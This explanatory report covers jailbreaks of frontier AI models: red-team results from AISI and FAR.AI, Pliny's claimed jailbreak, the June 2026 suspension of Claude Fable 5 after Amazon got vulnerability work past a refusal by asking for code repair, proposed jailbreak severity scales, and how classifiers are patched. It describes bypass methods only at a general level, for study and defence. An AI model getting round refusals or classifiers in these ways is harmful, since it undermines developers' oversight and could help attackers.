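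AISI's result was striking because OpenAI had called the system's safeguards its most robust yet, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. Real attackers would probably need longer, because they can't read the monitor's reasoning or see its decisions, though some might have much more time than AISI did.

AISI had jailbroken the previous model about as quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because the system it received had a configuration problem, so the public had no independent confirmation that the updates had worked.

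These results are about cyberattacks, whereas most of Anthropic's bounties were about weapons. Cyber safeguards may be easier to break. In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. This may be because much of an attacker's work looks like a defender's, so a strict cyber classifier would block many legitimate users.

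Davies reports that AISI needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on preventing biological misuse, and the difference suggests that this work has helped, although five hours is still not long.

He also found that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, which is unsurprising, since users who run a model on their own computers don't have to run the developer's classifiers.

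More capable models were not necessarily much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that safeguards improve when developers invest in them, not as a side effect of making models more intelligent. A weak correlation can't prove this on its own, but Sharma and colleagues also made an existing model far harder to jailbreak by adding classifiers, without making the model more intelligent.

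### How well do known jailbreaks work?

An attacker who lacks the skill to invent a jailbreak can try one from the internet. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested this by collecting 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and combining them. There were more than 100 million possible combinations, so the team chose 1,000 at random and had experts put together another 500. They usually adapted the published prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones.

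Under FAR.AI's 75% rule, 63 of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimated that finding one by random search would cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. At those prices, almost any attacker who could run the search could afford it, and a bounty of tens of thousands of dollars would be a waste of money.

In this test, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But AISI had found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and several for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the target's replies, so finding no universal jailbreak means that ready-made attacks are unlikely to work, but it is much weaker evidence that a patient expert would fail.

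Newer models do not always become harder to jailbreak in every domain. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, so testing only biology would have overstated the improvement.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme runs a related test on each new model, using its catalogue of jailbreaks that researchers have reported. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum.

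The decline is encouraging, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot convert the counts into success rates. He also does not say how harmful the answers were or how many kinds of request each jailbreak unlocked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, although 91 of 0DIN's attacks worked on it. The simplest explanation is that many of the 91 were narrow. If so, their success is weak evidence that the model would help with weapons.

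Fable 5 routes some requests on sensitive subjects to the less capable Opus 4.8. If any of the 11 answers came from Opus, they are weaker evidence about Fable 5. 0DIN also sells a tool for running such tests, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise that every new model still has vulnerabilities. Its counts nevertheless point to large gains for Anthropic, which runs against that interest.

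### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. Pliny said the method used several AI agents to write prompts and had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The post included screenshots and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt.

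Pliny's record is a reason to take the claim seriously, since Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier Pliny jailbreak as an example of a universal one. But that jailbreak, like other famous ones, was missing from the successful attacks in the 2024 bounty, so skill at getting past a model's refusals does not guarantee success against classifiers.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. Separate classifiers enforce the protections against the worst risks, and Anthropic said the examples did not show anyone getting past them. It also said the outputs were either public information or another model's work. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous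 content with Fable 5.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, particularly because the model passes some requests to Opus 4.8, which could account for outputs from another model. But outsiders can't check this explanation without the full conversations and someone qualified to judge them. The review was also limited to what Anthropic's monitoring could detect, and a jailbreak that got past the classifiers might also get past the monitoring.

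Part of the argument was over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Later that month the company introduced its category of minor jailbreaks, which would not count as jailbreaks by this standard. Pliny may well have got past some of Fable 5's refusals without finding anything that Anthropic's bounty would have paid for, in which case both sides were partly right.

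Hall blames the suspension of Fable 5 on Pliny's post, though other accounts attribute it to a report from Amazon. Whichever is correct, the publicity a jailbreak gets is a poor guide to its severity. Experts broke Anthropic's two-stage design, but that result appears in a footnote and attracted less attention than Pliny's screenshots.

### Crowds and experts

Experts have generally found universal jailbreaks in far fewer hours than crowds. The demo's crowd took about 3,700 hours to produce one, while AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. Most of that 600-fold difference may have nothing to do with skill, because the two groups attacked different companies' systems and targeted different subjects, and the 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed.

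FAR.AI's experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because experts and random search drew on the same 67 techniques and attacked the same models.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert combinations that were universal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
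| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

An expert's combination of techniques was 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok as one found by random search, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The experts used a small number of techniques that work well, whereas many random attempts included techniques that did nothing or made the attack worse. But both approaches tended to do best on the same pairs of domain and model. Across the ten pairs, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited known weak points more effectively but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

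That conclusion applies to a fixed list of techniques. An expert who can invent methods, write software and respond to what the target does has more options, as the people who broke Anthropic's two-stage design showed. Automated tools alone may not be enough. The best attack from OpenAI's very large automated search completed one task in ten, while AISI's staff found working universal jailbreaks in every round. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI may have strengthened the system between the two tests, but it suggests that people who understand the safeguards still add a lot to automated testing.

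The experts were faster partly because they had better information. OpenAI let AISI and the private organisations see why its monitor had flagged a prompt, so they could change the part that triggered it. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty had a description of the system's design but much less feedback, so they had to do more guessing about why an attack had failed.

Experience with a particular company also helps. OpenAI has used some of the same private organisations for many launches, and they have learned its rules, its safeguards and how it tends to fix them. Newcomers to a short bounty spend the first days learning what returning testers already know.

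Splitting the work among many people is another handicap. Participants in the demo averaged 11 hours each, while the successful attackers in Anthropic's later bounties typically needed about 30, and one needed 100. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of continuous learning, 339 people who each stop after 11 may never find it, even though they work 3,700 hours in total. They will mostly rediscover one another's early ideas. A bounty report that gave the hours of its ten most persistent participants would be more informative than one that gave only the total.

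Crowds are cheap, and they sometimes find problems the organiser wasn't looking for. The 2024 participants exposed a deployment mistake and a weakness in the grading, neither of which was a flaw in the classifiers Anthropic had set out to test. A large crowd may also include someone with an unusual approach whom no one would have thought to hire.

Only four of the 339 entries in the demo reached the end. A company could not easily have identified the people behind them in advance, but it could use an open contest to find such people and then pay them to keep testing, with more information about the safeguards and more time.

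## How severe a jailbreak is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Governments and developers had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one later that month, and the industry is still working on it.

### The order and its reversal

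Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a call with the White House. It was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

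On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

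On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also posted on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". As reported, neither statement includes a technical reason for lifting the controls.

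### What the two sides disagreed about

The government published very little of its case. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that, according to the government, a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which gave the model the capabilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. CyberScoop reported that a separate researcher's claim had also alarmed officials, who reasoned that if Americans could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

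Adversaries can copy a simple trick, and three days is not long, but the argument works only if the jailbreak gave them something they didn't already have. Anthropic says it didn't. The company reran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison with Kimi matters most because Kimi is openly available, so attackers could still use it after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

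Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other people can repeat them if they have Amazon's report. A larger limitation is that the tests covered only the flaws in that report. Mythos is valuable to attackers because it can find flaws that other models miss and combine several into one attack. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of these abilities, but its account doesn't include a test of the technique on much harder code. Officials may have worried about what the technique could do next, which a comparison on easy flaws doesn't show.

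Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but this is a weaker defence. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk subjects. This is clearly true in cybersecurity, where one answer can be enough to do harm. If Amazon's method had really produced Mythos-level results, its narrowness would not have made it much safer.

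The company objected more convincingly to the standard behind the order, saying that if a narrow potential jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 supports this objection. OpenAI first limited the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but released it to the public in July. By then the UK AI Security Institute had broken the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often with universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had worked to block each one, and officials had more time to consider the risks, but the published evidence of jailbreaks was far worse for GPT-5.6 than for Fable 5.

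### Katie Moussouris's assessment

The most detailed public account of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

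Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she considers helping them do so the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She thinks that developers cannot remove this ability without making their models worse at defence, and that foreign models not covered by export controls will match Mythos within months.

Her account helps explain why people saw the same output so differently. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can learn from the repair where the flaw was. A script that checks the repair may have to trigger the flaw in the original code, which makes it close to a demonstration exploit. Moussouris may therefore be describing as a test the same code that Anthropic calls a demonstration.

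On 12 June Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen involved previously known vulnerabilities, which may have been in the model's training data. The planted flaws could not have been, because researchers had just invented them. If the model found those too, Amazon's paper showed that it could find new flaws, although weaker models apparently could as well.

Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work under a different description, so Moussouris goes too far when she says it was not a bypass. But the result is hard to call dangerous. When Anthropic listed what its classifiers should block, it classed repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. By that list, Fable 5 arguably should not have refused the first request. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99%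 of cases, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could stop it. She was right about the drawback of blocking it, because the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They conceded that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but denied that they are uniquely good. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are evidence about what other models can do, not about the paper. Simon Willison (2026) also took her side after reading her account, pointing out that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

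Politics may have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which a single unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have made the dispute worse. If the source is right, better technical evidence might not have prevented the order.

### How Anthropic's severity scale works

Anthropic outlined its proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned and published a fuller draft in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale scores jailbreaks on four axes.

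| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the method works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or techniques |
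| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known method into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak's output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes months of prompting practice to use could still produce work that is useful to a professional hacker, and one that a beginner could use might produce nothing useful.

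Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those three, and the model was supposed to replace that expert's judgment.

The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes sense if the points work like a logarithmic scale, as Anthropic suggests the levels do. If each point represents a threefold increase in what its axis measures, adding points across the axes multiplies those quantities together. For example, a method that helps three times as much, on three times as many targets, scores two points higher and does nine times the damage.

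A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does no extra damage, however many people use it. Adding points for each factor, unlike multiplying them, could still give it a score above zero. For example, a famous trick for getting a model to recite a textbook could collect points for being easy, public and broad. The scale therefore needs Anthropic's special rule that scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0.

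For other findings, the initial level is a minimum that assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because one of the outputs is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to block the method, or because attackers could combine it with another unfixed jailbreak. The one-way rule makes sense because a developer under pressure will usually want a lower rating, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. But the rule doesn't restrict the scores that go into the sum. A company that wants a low rating can still give a low score for capability gain, and if it can justify a zero, no minimum applies.

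The scale would probably have given Amazon's jailbreak a zero. The method was easy to use and is now public, so it would score highly for weaponization and discoverability. But if Anthropic's tests are right, its capability gain was zero and the other scores don't matter. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether Fable 5 did anything that other available tools could not. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have investigated that together in a few days.

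### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. Attackers could take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written piece of text. The flaw caused alarm around the world when it became public in December 2021.

In the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell at different times. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak then would give attackers something extremely valuable and rate as severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today adds nothing and rates CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

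This is the right way to measure the harm one jailbreak adds. It also means a rating goes out of date, possibly without anyone fixing anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, since a capability that is advanced today may be an everyday defensive tool later. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

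The baseline can change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos did so in 56. In a different test, which required exploits that take full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, and running such a large model takes expensive hardware. But if the figures are roughly right, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's ability to write exploits would have been serious in June and less serious once GLM-5.3 was available.

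If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everybody else's models are rated less severe, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. A government that watched only the ratings could think the situation was improving. It would help if every rating included a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Developers should also publish how they choose that list, because deciding what counts as "widely available" can determine the rating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and the CJS draft does not fully resolve it.

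### Can a narrow jailbreak outrank a universal one?

Universality is only one of the four axes, so a narrow jailbreak can be more severe than a universal one. The table shows three invented cases. For simplicity, every axis runs from 0 to 4 and counts equally, though Anthropic may weight the axes differently.

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
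| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds one type of flaw that no other tool can find | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Helps a little with nearly every kind of attack, but needs skilled prompting | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| The same modest help, after someone publishes an easy tool for getting it | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

The narrow method scores two points higher than the universal one, which seems right, because a serious attacker gains more from a supply of undiscovered flaws than from a little help with everything. The biological bounties, by contrast, reserve their top prizes for universal jailbreaks. A cyber bounty that did the same would miss some of the worst findings.

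The published tool is harder to judge because its total of 13 is the highest of the three, even though it gives each attacker only a little help. If thousands of petty criminals use it, the combined damage could be greater. But a government worried about attacks on power stations would probably care more about the method that finds new flaws. A simple sum doesn't show whether a total reflects many small harms or one enormous harm. Anthropic's assessors could raise the narrow method's rating at their discretion, but they could not lower the tool's.

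### Who decides the score?

Anthropic wrote the scale while defending itself against an accusation that would carry little weight under it. That does not make the scale wrong, and comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible. But a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, and capability gain, the most important axis, leaves the most room for argument. Techzine complained that Anthropic was trying to write a rulebook for the entire industry.

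Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same problem about ownership. It suggests moving work on the scale to a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS, and so has an interest in the outcome. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so the move would reduce those companies' control over the scale but keep them involved.

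Having someone else check the scores would matter more than a change of owner. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests Anthropic's systems, so it could run the comparison with other models itself. According to Anthropic, the centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the new classifier. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but it doesn't establish how severe Amazon's jailbreak was, and the public has only Anthropic's account of the centre's view. The person reporting a jailbreak could also propose a score, so that any disagreement would at least be on record.

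### Why the scale covers only cyberattacks

Anthropic designed CJS for cyber jailbreaks, and it would not work for biological weapons without substantial changes. Its capability axis gives the highest score to jailbreaks that help experts. In biology the main worry is helping novices, so a jailbreak that gave experts nothing new could still be very dangerous. Breadth would probably need more weight too.

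Mozilla's 0DIN programme scores jailbreaks differently, using some of the same factors. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) gives a score from 0 to 10 based on four parts: the share of companies whose models the jailbreak works on (25% of the score), the share of individual models it works on (15%), the share of subjects it can be adapted to (30%), and how much of the forbidden content the answers contain (30%). 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a jailbreak that works against three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers that are 80% complete. The parts contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a score of 6.95.

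*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes scoring modules for illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. JEF is easier to calculate than CJS, and two people should get similar results, but it doesn't account for what the attacker could already do. A method that works on every company's model scores higher on JEF, whereas under CJS this may suggest that the attacker gains little from any one model. JEF is therefore more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and CJS for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

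### The comparison with software flaws

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example of the kind of shared standard that jailbreaks lack. Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell received a 10 in 2021 and still has that score, because CVSS rates the flaw itself and a server that nobody has updated is as exposed as ever. The jailbreak in Anthropic's example is only CJS-0 because CJS rates how much a jailbreak helps someone looking for the flaw, and that help is no longer useful.

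People also misuse CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber argues that for years the US government and many companies treated a high score as a reason to repair a flaw urgently, even though the score doesn't show whether anybody is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process called SSVC. Many security teams also use EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

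The CJS axes have a similar gap. They cover how easily someone could use a jailbreak, but not whether criminals are already using it. Anthropic does give active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class, and says it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed such a case. The scale would be better if evidence of real use raised the rating.

Resilient Cyber also wants a jailbreak score to reflect where the model is running, since a customer-service chatbot can do less harm than an agent with access to a company's live systems. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft similarly says people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone. Considering where the model is running is essential for prompt injection, where the danger depends on what the victim's agent can do. It matters less for the jailbreaks that bounties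 cover, because the attacker is the user and will choose the version of the model with the most useful tools. A developer should score a jailbreak for that version, and companies that build on the model can then adjust the score themselves.

### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

Anthropic published its scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. The company is developing the scale with its Glasswing partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose researchers' report started the dispute. El lado del mal says Anthropic will use the scale to measure what researchers submit to its cyber programme on HackerOne, and welcomes the programme as a sign that companies now take jailbreaks more seriously.

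In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest thing yet to a successor. Like the earlier proposal, it covers only cyber jailbreaks, and its four factors are nearly the same: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two proposals strikingly similar, though the publication could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one.

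Assessors score each factor from 0 to 3. Gain and scope make up a severity rating, deployment and discovery make up a likelihood rating, and the two combine into a final rating from low to critical. Separating severity from likelihood lets a reader tell a dangerous but obscure method from a weak but popular one. Capability gain also limits how low or high the rest of the rating can go. This should stop an easy, public method that offers attackers very little, such as the published tool in the invented example, from reaching a high rating.

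The Forum instead gives a jailbreak the top capability score, 3, if the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. This resembles how Anthropic grades answers in its biological bounties, and it is easier to test than whether an output would speed up an expert. A zero still means that the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, so the baseline changes as those tools do. The Forum says developers should handle findings that score zero through their ordinary policies rather than ignore them.

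A method gets the full 3 for scope if, without redesign, it works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Such a method could still fail on most other requests and fall far short of a universal jailbreak. A method that works on all kinds of attack would get the same score for scope, although it would be much more useful to an attacker.

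A method scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, specialised infrastructure or privileged access of the kind companies give trusted testers. The UK AI Security Institute had such access when it broke GPT-5.6, so its jailbreaks might get a low likelihood rating even though they took only hours to develop. A low rating is reasonable if outsiders couldn't find them. But an attacker may find the same method through luck or patience, and the rating would then have given the developer a reason to delay fixing it.

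The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the framework before then. Amazon, Anthropic and a government laboratory could test the framework by scoring the June jailbreak separately and publishing their scores. If they still disagreed about the capability gain, the Forum could rewrite that part of the framework first.

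## How developers patch a jailbreak

A classifier scores each conversation using a vast set of numbers it learned from examples, and blocks the conversation if the score is too high. A jailbreak gets past the classifier by wording a harmful request so that the score stays low. The classifier has no faulty line of code that an engineer could correct to stop the attack, as is usually possible with a software flaw. Developers can instead change the classifier to score requests worded that way higher, but nobody can list every wording that belongs to the same method, so some variants still work.

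A patch may not block every attempt to use a jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique for jailbreaking Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 variations would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through in those cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. With a more dangerous technique, the developer would also need to stop people from trying 100 times.

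A fix can also block more harmless requests, because the same numbers determine their scores. A developer can't find out how many more without testing the fix on a lot of ordinary traffic.

### From suspending accounts to redesigning the safeguard

Developers can respond to a jailbreak in several ways, and the quick ones tend to be crude. The times below for suspending accounts, lowering the threshold and adding a classifier are rough estimates. The other times come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections the company requires for its more capable models.

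| Remedy | Time needed | What it stops | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes, once the company has found them | The people caught using the method | Anyone else can still use it |
| Lower the blocking threshold | Hours | Attacks that scored just below the old threshold | Blocks more harmless requests of every kind |
| Add a classifier for the reported behaviour | Hours to weeks | Most attempts to get that behaviour | Blocks harmless requests that resemble it |
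| Retrain on generated variants | 1 to 10 days | The reported method and similar ones | May miss methods that work differently |
| Redesign the safeguard | Weeks to months | A whole class of attacks | Slow and expensive |

A company has to find an attacker's account before it can suspend it. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, which can be slower because no user is waiting for an answer. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys. Suspension works best against an attacker who needs many attempts. It does little to stop the use of a published method, because thousands of people may have copied it and a suspended user can open another account.

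A developer can add a classifier quickly by giving an existing language model written instructions about what to block. But Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers they had trained for the job refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run than instructed ones. An instructed classifier is therefore more useful as a stopgap while the company trains a better one. Anthropic had its classifier for the Amazon technique ready within three weeks of the government's order, and spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with officials.

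Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak based on whether it is public, how many questions it works on, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what a fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users. In June 2026, the company said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports of cyber jailbreaks.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

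Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because their training starts with a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block and allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, restrict advice on acquiring controlled chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on harmful examples could learn to block chemistry altogether.

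Sharma and colleagues then had an unguarded model write questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreaking techniques to them. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they added many harmless conversations from contractors rather than users. The method makes it fairly easy to cover a new danger, because the developer can write new rules and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

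The team trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks what the user writes, including attempts to get around the output classifier. The output classifier scores the model's answer again after every token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so checking only the finished answer would be too late.

At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises this loss, or total penalty:

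L = λN + B(y, p₁) + B(y, p₂) + … + B(y, pₙ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p₁ to pₙ are the classifier's estimates after each of the answer's n tokens. B is the penalty for a wrong estimate, equal to −ln p for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. If an answer is harmful, the penalty is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1, so confident mistakes get large penalties. N is the ordinary language-model penalty for failing to predict the next token. It discourages the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

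Adding a penalty at every token teaches the classifier to recognise harm early, but it doesn't quite match how the system works in use. Once the classifier stops an answer, it can't change its mind, so the highest score so far is what matters. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the estimate gradually during training:

pₖ = (1 − ω)sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

At the start of training, the classifier's raw score at each token counts separately. By three-quarters of the way through, only the highest score so far counts. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the token that produced it.

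The system stops an answer when the classifier's score reaches the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might catch seven of the harmful ones and block 100 harmless ones. At 0.6, it might catch nine and block 400. Blocking 300 more harmless conversations to stop two more attacks may be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for minor misuse.

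Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

The prototype classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on that traffic and required 23.7% more compute. The changes included many more rules about harmless content, new thresholds, more varied training data and a smaller model for the classifiers.

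The 0.38 figure is a rough estimate, based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It is also an average over all users, and the increase was more noticeable for the minority who asked about chemistry. The classifiers behind this figure covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules on CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

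### Retraining on variants of a reported jailbreak

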